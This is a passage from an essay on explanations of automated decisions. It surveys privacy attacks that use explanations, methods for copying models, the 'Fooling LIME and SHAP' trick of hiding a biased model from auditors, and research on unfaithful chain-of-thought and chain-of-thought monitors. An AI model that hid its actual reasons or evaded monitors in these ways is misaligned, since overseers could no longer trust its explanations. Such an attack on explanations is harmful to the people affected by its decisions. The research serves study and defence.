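An explanation can itself be a sensitive record. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, Luo and colleagues demonstrated an attack on commercial machine learning services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They sent in their own inputs and learned how these related to the Shapley values that came back. They could then estimate another customer's private inputs from that customer's Shapley values. Toma and Kikuchi later showed that with a linear regression and exact Shapley values, an attacker can recover the inputs without error.

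The loan example shows how this works. Against the same reference applicant, each of the four possible applicants has a different pair of Shapley values:

| Applicant | Points for income | Points for history |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary income, long history | 0 | 0 |
| low income, long history | 10 | 0 |
| ordinary income, short history | 0 | 20 |
| low income, short history | 25 | 35 |

A broker who has submitted enough test applications could draw up this table himself. If he then sees a report that gives 25 points to income and 35 to history, he knows that the applicant has a low income and a short history, even if the lender has blacked out both.

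Duddu and Boutet, also in the review, inferred people's race or sex from explanations. This worked even when the developers had left that attribute out of the model, because other inputs correlate with it. Both attacks work whether or not the person's record was in the training data. The attacker must obtain the person's report through a breach, an interception or careless sharing, so a lender should guard the explanation as carefully as the application.

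Researchers can also look for personal facts about a user inside the model. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an open language model to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. To give users more control, they displayed these estimates and let users change them and see how the model's answers changed. But an operator could run the same classifiers without showing users the estimates, and save them. An operator who has the conversation could also ask another language model to guess the user's age from the text. Tools for reading a model's internals therefore make profiling somewhat easier, but the storage of profiles is the bigger danger.

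### Who was in the training data

Explaining a decision to one person may expose someone else whose record the developer used to train the model. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested this with membership inference, an attack meant to determine whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, identifying someone's record as part of the training data reveals that they have HIV.

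Shokri and colleagues mostly studied feature attributions based on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes very slightly. Training tends to push the boundary between outcomes away from the training records, so small changes to those records have little effect and the numbers in their explanations vary less. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the numbers in its explanation vary less than a chosen threshold. Shokri and colleagues ran 100 such attacks on each dataset. Half of the records in each attack came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

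The attack did better than guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. The models trained on those records had partly memorised them. The Texas model, for example, was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones. The attack did no better than guessing on census records and data about diabetic patients, which had far fewer features and produced models that memorised little or nothing. It also failed on two sets of images, even though those models had memorised a good deal, because gradients vary so much from one image to the next.

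Two further results make the threat look smaller. First, attackers did no better than guessing when they used explanations from LIME or from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Shokri and colleagues suspect, however, that both methods resist the attack because they feed the model unrealistic inputs, which would also make the explanations less faithful. Second, they found that combining an explanation with the model's prediction worked no better than using whichever was more revealing, so an attacker who can already see the model's confidence in each outcome may gain little from an explanation.

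Explanations that cite past cases pose a much greater privacy risk. Some methods explain a prediction by listing the training records that influenced it most. On data with many features, Shokri and colleagues could use these lists to reconstruct almost the whole training set. Unusual records influence the model more, so members of minorities ran a higher risk of exposure. A lender, for example, should not tell an applicant that she resembles named borrowers who defaulted.

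Later attacks on counterfactual explanations have had mixed success. Oksuz and colleagues describe one that uses the distance between a person's record and the nearest approved case. On one credit dataset, it identified about 5% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, but in several other tests it was close to guessing. They also report that *DeepLeak* (2026) cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% by trimming explanations, hiding parts of them or adding noise, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3%.

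### Copying and gaming the model

Publishing a model's logic mostly harms the firm that owns it. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed how quickly somebody could copy a model from gradient explanations. For a linear model with inputs $x$ and weights $w$, the gradient is simply the weights:

$$f(x) = \langle w, x \rangle, \qquad \nabla_x f(x) = w$$

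A single explanation can reveal the whole model. For a neural network with one hidden layer of $h$ units and $d$ inputs, about $h \log h$ gradient queries are provably enough to reconstruct the model under certain conditions. Somebody who saw only the outputs would need at least on the order of $dh$ queries.

They then trained copies of real networks, either on the outputs alone or on the outputs and gradients together.

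| Network | Queries with gradients | Queries with outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, handwritten digits | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional, small colour photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

For two larger networks, the reduction was only about tenfold. SmoothGrad helped attackers copy a model as much as plain gradients did, although in Shokri and colleagues' tests it revealed nothing about whether a record was in the training data. This illustrates Oksuz and colleagues' conclusion that no type of explanation is uniformly unsafe, since the risk depends on what the attacker wants.

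Applicants are more likely to receive counterfactuals than gradients, but counterfactuals also help people copy a model. In a study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, Aïvodji and colleagues sent 1,000 queries to a model trained on census data and used the counterfactuals to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Others have used counterfactuals to recover decision trees exactly. In the loan example, one letter that offers both counterfactuals discloses the outcome for three of the four possible applicants.

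Attacks that use explanations to copy a model require someone who can choose the inputs and keep asking for explanations. A lender can largely prevent this by giving each refused applicant one explanation of their own case, sent only after a real application. Copying can harm individuals indirectly, because an attacker can use the copy to prepare attacks on private data. Otherwise the harm is commercial, and courts already have ways to weigh a trade secret against a person's right to an explanation.

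Milli and colleagues also mention that people may find it easier to game a model once they know how it works, which would make it less accurate. This risk depends on which inputs the model uses. Telling an applicant that she needs a longer credit history doesn't let her fake one, and if she gets a better-paid job in response, the lender should benefit too. But a fraudster who learns that a bank only reviews transfers above a certain size can avoid review by making smaller ones. The risk of gaming is therefore a fair reason to keep fraud thresholds confidential, but not to refuse to explain an ordinary loan decision.

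### Keeping less, for fewer purposes

The main legal protection against function creep is purpose limitation. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They must also delete or anonymise the data once those purposes no longer require it. A lender that kept loan applications to answer complaints could not simply pass them to employers.

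Purpose limitation works best against function creep inside the institution that holds the data. It is less effective against a court or police force with its own legal power to demand records, and the New York order shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete data during a lawsuit. The EU's rule on crash recorders gives stronger protection because it also limits what the device can store, so an official who wanted to misuse the data would find nothing in it that identifies the car's owner.

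Short retention gives the same kind of protection. OpenAI's zero-retention customers were safe from the preservation order without having to contest it. Bryson has robots overwrite their logs for a similar reason, and compares those logs to an aircraft's black box. But short retention hurts people who find out late that something went wrong. If the loan applicant takes a year to discover that her recorded income was wrong, a lender that deletes its logs after a month can't tell her how it happened. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, subject to data protection law. A sensible rule would tie retention to the deadline for complaints and require deletion soon afterwards, unless a dispute has begun.

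Redaction is a less dependable remedy. People describe their jobs, illnesses and families to chatbots, so removing names and addresses may not hide who they are. Removing more can make the evidence unusable. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the newspapers' allegations, states that OpenAI's sample of 20 million chats contained so many redactions that the court called it unusable. In the loan example, redacting the applicant's income and history hides nothing from someone who can recover them from the Shapley values.

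Developers can also train models with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single training record has much influence on the result. Oksuz and colleagues warn that this protects the people in the training data but not the person whose case the lender is explaining. To protect that person, they recommend ordinary security measures: encryption, strict limits on who can open the report, a record of who opens it, and a date for deleting it.

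Secrecy also helps conceal surveillance by whoever runs the system. According to Сизов, the newspapers allege that before they sued, OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations for its own analysis of copying. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, in which two users allege that staff at outside companies read millions of conversations without consent. No court has ruled on whether these claims are true. If they are, withholding the logs from outsiders did not keep them private, and users learned of the practices only because somebody sued. The foreign students whose posts the US State Department searched with an AI tool were worse off, because the department wouldn't tell them what it had found.

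Much of the disclosure that would expose function creep or surveillance involves no personal data. An operator can publish what data it stores, how long it keeps it, which staff and contractors can read it, and how often courts and police have asked for it, without releasing any conversations.

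## Whether explanations are accurate, and the case for interpretable models

The dispute over a right to reasons is partly factual. A duty to explain does little for applicants if institutions' explanations are often wrong, or if a lender can pick whichever true explanation suits it. Researchers have tested for both problems since 2019, mostly in feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. The results are bad enough that some people would rather stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions than keep explaining them.

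### Choosing the comparison

The refused loan applicant had a low income and a short credit history, and scored 80. When the lender compared her with someone who had an ordinary income and a long history, SHAP gave 25 points to income and 35 to history. Suppose it compares her instead with someone who has a long history but also a low income, and who scores 30. Swapping one low income for another changes nothing, so

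$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-80) = 0$$

$$\phi_{\text{history}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(80-30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-30) = 50$$

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Points for income | Points for history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary income, long history | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| low income, long history | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| ordinary income, short history | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The model, the applicant and the refusal are the same in every row, and the arithmetic is always correct. A lender that expects complaints about its treatment of poor people could use the second row and truthfully tell the applicant that her credit history accounts for the whole gap. It could also defend that choice, since comparing people on similar incomes sounds fair.

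*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations produced after a model's decision fail when the people giving and receiving them have conflicting interests. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most useful explanation, but a bank that refuses a loan wants one that the applicant can't contest. The bank can get one without lying because it chooses the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and the model itself. Changing only the model can change the explanation, even when the prediction stays the same. On data about diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) made the same prediction 94% of the time, but their SHAP explanations of a shared prediction could be quite different.

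The choice of reference data is most worrying when it involves a protected characteristic. If a lender explains why it refused a woman a loan by comparing her only with other women, SHAP always assigns her sex a value of zero, no matter how heavily the model penalises women.

Bordt and colleagues also claim that a complicated opaque model has no single true reason for its decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. This seems too pessimistic. In the loan example, the four scores contain everything the model does, and the three rows only summarise them differently. A regulator could choose one summary as a convention. The official commentary on American credit notices already comes close to this by naming two comparisons that lenders may use. If a rule required one comparison, lenders would lose their easiest choice, though they would still choose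 the model.

Counterfactual explanations also let whoever provides them choose which one to give. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a widely used dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender that tells a woman she would have got her loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but the lender doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man.

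Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect this. Their hypothetical provider claimed to pick the counterfactual that changed the fewest features, but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the provider's full code found no evidence of this in the first ten cases, but found it in eight of the first 100. Detection is harder for an auditor who doesn't know the random settings, because the results vary so much by chance. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the censored procedure changed fewer features on average than the uncensored one. Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should make providers commit to a procedure in advance rather than rely on detecting abuse later.

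### Hiding a biased model

A provider can also build a model to deceive the explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that both methods query the model with altered inputs, many of which don't resemble real people. They trained a detector to tell the artificial cases from the real ones and put it in front of two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

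The biased model $f$ decided by race alone in two datasets and by sex alone in German Credit. The model $\psi$ used only a harmless feature. Real people therefore got decisions from $f$, while LIME and SHAP were mostly given outputs from $\psi$. Slack and colleagues counted how often this kept race or sex from ranking as the most important feature in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
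| 6,172 Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 American communities | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was somewhat harder to fool when $\psi$ used two harmless features, with success rates of 67% and 71% on the first two datasets. The version built to fool LIME reproduced the biased decisions perfectly on new cases, whereas the one built to fool SHAP matched them only 75% to 91% of the time.

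The experiment shows that a clean SHAP report can't prove a model is fair. It doesn't show that such reports are usually false, since someone has to deliberately write the attack into the code. An auditor who checked the lending decisions could also detect the fraud without any explanation method, because a lender that approves men and refuses women has very different approval rates for the two. Bordt and colleagues argue more generally that an examiner with enough access to check the explanations also has enough access to test the model, and that testing the model is the better option.

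Detection of manipulated explanations has also improved. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats the attack and reports that AXE, a measure of explanation quality, scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones every time.

### Disagreement without dishonesty

Explanations of the same prediction can conflict even when nobody is manipulating them. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

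Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets of people, news articles and photographs. They measured whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect.

- On a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
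- On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement). Two other methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

In one study, practitioners were shown conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them. In 86% of answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know.

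*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some of this disagreement is to be expected, because the methods often compute different quantities. For example, one method may measure the effect of a tiny change in income, while another measures the effect of replacing a low income with an ordinary one. The paper proposes that before analysts report a real conflict, they check that both methods explain the same output against the same baseline and that neither has a large approximation error. This check is useful to a data scientist but does little for an applicant whose letter lists "main factors" without specifying which quantity the lender computed.

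It also can't account for disagreement within a single method. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and the same people, changing only the random sample of 100 past cases used as the reference. For one German applicant who was refused a loan, the top three factors were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in a second.

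That example is extreme. For the same type of neural network, the most important feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs on German Credit. But on Give Me Some Credit, a larger set of borrowers, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. Explanations of high-confidence predictions were not reliably more stable. The usual stability measure, which adds up how far the importance scores moved, did not reveal this because small movements can reorder features with similar scores.

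A lender could reduce the problem by using more reference cases, which takes more computing time, or by using a model for which software can calculate the shares exactly. Fixing the random sample would make the letter repeatable but no less arbitrary. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. In a letter, it would be simpler to list only the factors that stay near the top in every run.

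Changing the model can affect an explanation as much as changing the sample. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that different families of model produce different SHAP attributions even when their predictions are the same. If two equally accurate models refuse the same woman for different reasons, each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but the reasons she receives depend partly on which model the lender chose.

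### A ranking and a warning label

Two papers from 2026 try to make explanation methods usable under the EU's AI Act. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the scores by how strongly they thought each article required the property. SHAP came first throughout, with 0.80 out of 1 for the right to an explanation in Article 86, 0.84 for the duties towards deployers in Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for technical documentation.

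The ranking's weakness is that its marks are judgements, although the researchers revised every one of ChatGPT's initial marks against the literature. SHAP got 4 out of 5 for both stability and resistance to manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Hwang and Slack. If both marks were 2, the same formula would give SHAP 0.67 for Article 86 and put it just behind Anchors, a method that explains decisions with short rules. Sovrano and colleagues found that the ranking held when they changed the legal weights, but they didn't vary the marks. They also say that a high score doesn't prove compliance. A lender should probably use the ranking to decide which methods to look into.

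In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that people wrongly infer more from an explanation than it states. Someone told that $14,000 in savings would have got her the loan will assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the offer will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, neither has to be true. They propose that providers attach an explanation card to each explanation, stating how far the reader can rely on it.

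Their example is a German applicant who needs 100 DM in savings. His card states that any higher amount would also work, as long as he doesn't open a checking account. It adds that his housing and other loans make no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might. A card for the applicant in the loan example could state that an ordinary income would be enough whatever her credit history, which is true of all the cases in the table.

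They also design a card for doctors who use SHAP. A doctor who sees that SHAP gives older patients more points for age might conclude that a patient's predicted risk would rise as he got older. In one of their examples the risk would fall, because changing the age also changes the points given to other features. The card plots how far the prediction moves when only age changes, and a wide band means the doctor should not read the SHAP chart that way.

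This is a real improvement because it requires the provider to do the checking. However, the provider still chooses which explanation to put on the card, and nobody has yet tested whether people understand the cards. The model behind the loan card is also a decision tree, which anyone can read directly, so the limits of the advice are easy to state. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still give the reader no information beyond the prediction. According to Günther and colleagues' summary of its result, feature attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. The method therefore works best on simple models, where it is least needed.

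### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain its own answer in ordinary prose, which is much easier to read than a chart, but the explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer.

In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain the outcomes of invented decisions about jobs, credit, medical care and legal risk, then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision about the same person. The models produced 396 of the 400 opposite justifications, and technical errors prevented the other four. If a model will justify either outcome, its justification is not evidence of how anyone reached the decision.

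Veldanda tested whether the explanations differed when only the person's name or group changed. He found differences in length, tone and vocabulary, but he measured only the size of each difference, not its direction, so almost any variation in wording would count. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much the wording varies regardless of group.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a better candidate for a faithful explanation because the model can use it to reach its answer, but early tests were discouraging. As Veldanda recounts, Turpin and colleagues found that models gave answers driven by stereotypes that their written reasoning never mentioned. Lanham and colleagues found that answers depended on the written reasoning more in some tasks than in others, and often less in larger models.

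In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did so 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the test is a good one for any lender that wants to rely on written reasoning. The lender could add an irrelevant detail to an application, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the reasons mention the detail.

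Written reasoning is more likely to show what a model is doing when the model needs it to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons, Jenner and colleagues gave models tasks hard enough that they had to work through the steps in text. The models struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor that read the text, unless the researchers gave them substantial help. This is encouraging for people who supervise AI agents on long tasks. It helps less with a loan refusal, because a model can judge a short application in one step and then write reasons that fit its decision.

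### Reading the network itself

Researchers could avoid relying on the model's own account if they could read its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it incorrectly described carrying the one, as children learn at school.

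In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues said that the technique gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each prompt took a lot of expert effort.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

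This kind of monitor can be useful even if it catches a model's odd behavior only some of the time, but an explanation owed to a particular person has to be accurate about her case. Nobody yet understands the internals of large language models well enough to guarantee that accuracy, and a lender that bought its model from an outside company might not have access to the internals at all.

### Rudin's argument

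Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining black-box models is the wrong approach when the stakes are high. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model. If it were, it would compute the same thing, and nobody would need the original.

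The loan example is small enough to show this. Here is a faithful account of the lender's opaque model:

| Line | Points |
|---|---|
| everyone starts with | 20 |
| low income | add 10 |
| short credit history | add 20 |
| both | add a further 30 |

These four lines give all four scores exactly, so a lender that had them could delete its neural network and make every decision from the table. But an explanation that leaves something out will be wrong for some applicants. Rudin says that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, people can't trust them, and so can't trust the model either.

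Rudin's argument works well against a simpler model meant to imitate the opaque one, and against LIME, which fits such a model around a single case. It works less well against a counterfactual. "An ordinary income would have got you the loan" is entirely true of this applicant, though a bank couldn't use it to decide other applications. An explanation of one decision can therefore be faithful without replacing the model. But it will be incomplete, and the lender will have chosen what to leave out, so Bordt's objection still applies.

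Rudin has practical reasons too. People make mistakes when entering data, and an opaque model makes those mistakes hard to notice. She cites a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake in his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and prisons use to predict reoffending. If a lender using the table above left a digit off an applicant's ordinary income, the applicant would see at once that it had been counted as low.

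She also thinks that explanations help companies keep selling opaque models. A company can't easily charge for a rule that fits on an index card, so it has reason to sell a secret model with explanations attached. Her strongest proposal is that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder version would make organisations that introduce an opaque model report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The milder rule seems hard to object to, because it would cost a lender little and would replace a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for the particular case.

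### Whether accuracy suffers

Many people assume that a model has to be opaque to be accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or income. One of her examples is a rule list fitted to data on Florida defendants. It predicts a new arrest if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences;
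- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

This was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 pieces of information. But COMPAS is right only about two-thirds of the time, so the comparison may mainly show that reoffending is hard to predict.

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of readable model with seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off. Bordt and colleagues were not arguing for either side, but their figures are consistent with this finding. On the German Credit dataset, a model that combines many decision trees was right 76% of the time, and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, was right 74% of the time.

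Rudin's explanation is that many quite different models usually fit a tabular dataset about equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple. This isn't guaranteed for every dataset, and finding the simple model can take more skill and computing time than training an opaque one. Small differences in accuracy can also matter. If the two-point difference on German Credit held for a bank with a million applications, 20,000 more people would get the wrong result. Some lenders and applicants would reasonably want the more accurate model.

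The best-known case for interpretable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The neural network was the most accurate. Its AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random survivor, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a separate rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

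Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. If a hospital had used this pattern to send them home, some of them could have died. The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned the pattern, and decided against using the network. They could have corrected for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had found.

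Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), with data on 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor can inspect and change the curve for age or the contribution of asthma. The model had an AUC of 0.858, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. It again gave asthma patients a lower risk, and also people with chronic lung disease or a history of heart disease, but this time doctors could see all three patterns in the model.

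Ordinary testing would have missed the fault in the asthma rule. It uses patients who received the hospital's usual care, so the rule would have made the model look more accurate. A trial that sent home patients the model rated low-risk might have exposed the fault, but by harming people. Reading the model was cheaper and safer. Doctors still had to recognise the problem, because the curve shows that asthma patients died less often but not that intensive care was the reason.

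### How readable, and to whom

Interpretable models make some of the earlier problems easier. In a purely additive model, as Günther and colleagues explain, each feature's SHAP value depends on that feature alone, so the chart that misled the doctor would be accurate. Hinns and colleagues show that limiting a model's complexity can expose some cherry-picking, because a simple model can't produce every combination of counterfactuals. Banks have used linear scorecards for decades, so a rule requiring interpretable models would be familiar to them.

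The lender could still choose the points table that suits it best from several equally accurate ones, and Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on how well interpretable models work when their owner has something to hide. A readable model also doesn't help an applicant who never sees it. A model with 46 curves may be readable to a hospital's specialists but mean very little to a patient.

Rudin's claim is weakest for images, sound and text. A single pixel means nothing, so a points table for pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. She and her colleagues have built image models that compare parts of a picture, such as a bird's head or wing, with similar parts of training pictures. These models identified bird species almost as accurately as ordinary networks. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, and Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That...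 Does It?* (2021) that this measure can differ badly from a person's judgment. For general language tasks, nobody has an interpretable model that performs nearly as well as the large opaque ones.

Developers can sometimes split the work into steps, as in the Moorfields eye system described earlier, where a doctor can check the step before the diagnosis. A lender could go further and use a language model only to extract an applicant's income from her payslips and bank statements. The lender would then show her the figure and make the decision with a points table. The extraction would remain opaque, but the applicant knows what she earns and could correct a wrong figure.

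## Whether explanations help people challenge or catch wrong decisions

A legal duty to explain is worthwhile only if somebody can use the explanation. When a model scores a loan application, the loan officer reviewing it would use the explanation to decide whether to trust the score, and the applicant would use it to decide whether to challenge the score. The applicant can spot a wrong income figure more easily than the officer can.

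Researchers have run many experiments on people in the officer's position. A common result is that explanations make people follow the AI more often, whether or not it is right.

### Seeing inside a simple model

Rudin's case for interpretable models relies partly on the assumption that people will notice mistakes in a model they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 3,800 people online, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

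In the first experiment, people who saw the formula of a two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who used an eight-feature model and couldn't see its formula. They should have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high. People who could see the model's formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. This is surprising, because anyone who read the formula could see that it added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

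Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the unusual layouts. Two later experiments support this. In one, people estimated all the prices themselves before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the other, some people got a note pointing out the unusual layouts, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

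The pneumonia model, in which doctors spotted the false pattern about asthma, is still a good argument for readable models. Those doctors were examining the model itself, whereas the people in these experiments were pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee. Readable models probably help specialists who check a model before release more than staff who use it every day. A lender could have specialists study its points table, and could also warn loan officers when an application is unusual.

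### Agreeing with the AI when it is wrong

Many earlier experiments had found that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of them the AI was much better at the task than the people were. For example, people predicting someone's income bracket were right 65% of the time alone and 73% of the time with the AI and its explanations, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had just copied the AI. In a task like that, anything that makes people defer to the AI will look like a benefit.

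Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the review or a short written argument. People earned more for correct answers, and those judging reviews could earn a bonus, but not by simply copying the AI.

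On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so they were correcting some of its mistakes. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this may be because most people could see those mistakes for themselves.

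They also tried showing people the argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate. To correct the AI, people had to know the right answer as well as doubt the wrong one.

Later experiments mostly show that the benefit is small. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks where people choose between set options. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary from person to person) compared with no help, but by only 0.09 compared with AI advice alone. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of the people who had only the advice.

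Even that may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with unclear randomisation. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples of similar cases added 0.07, and counterfactuals took away 0.02, but these differences could also be due to chance.

### Doctors and a biased model

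The people in Bansal's experiments weren't experts, but explanations have also been tested with professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a research review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

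Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a model that is seriously wrong. In their study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from their notes, test results and chest X-rays, first without AI and then with a model's predictions. Half the predictions came from a standard model and half from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most affected the prediction.

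Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

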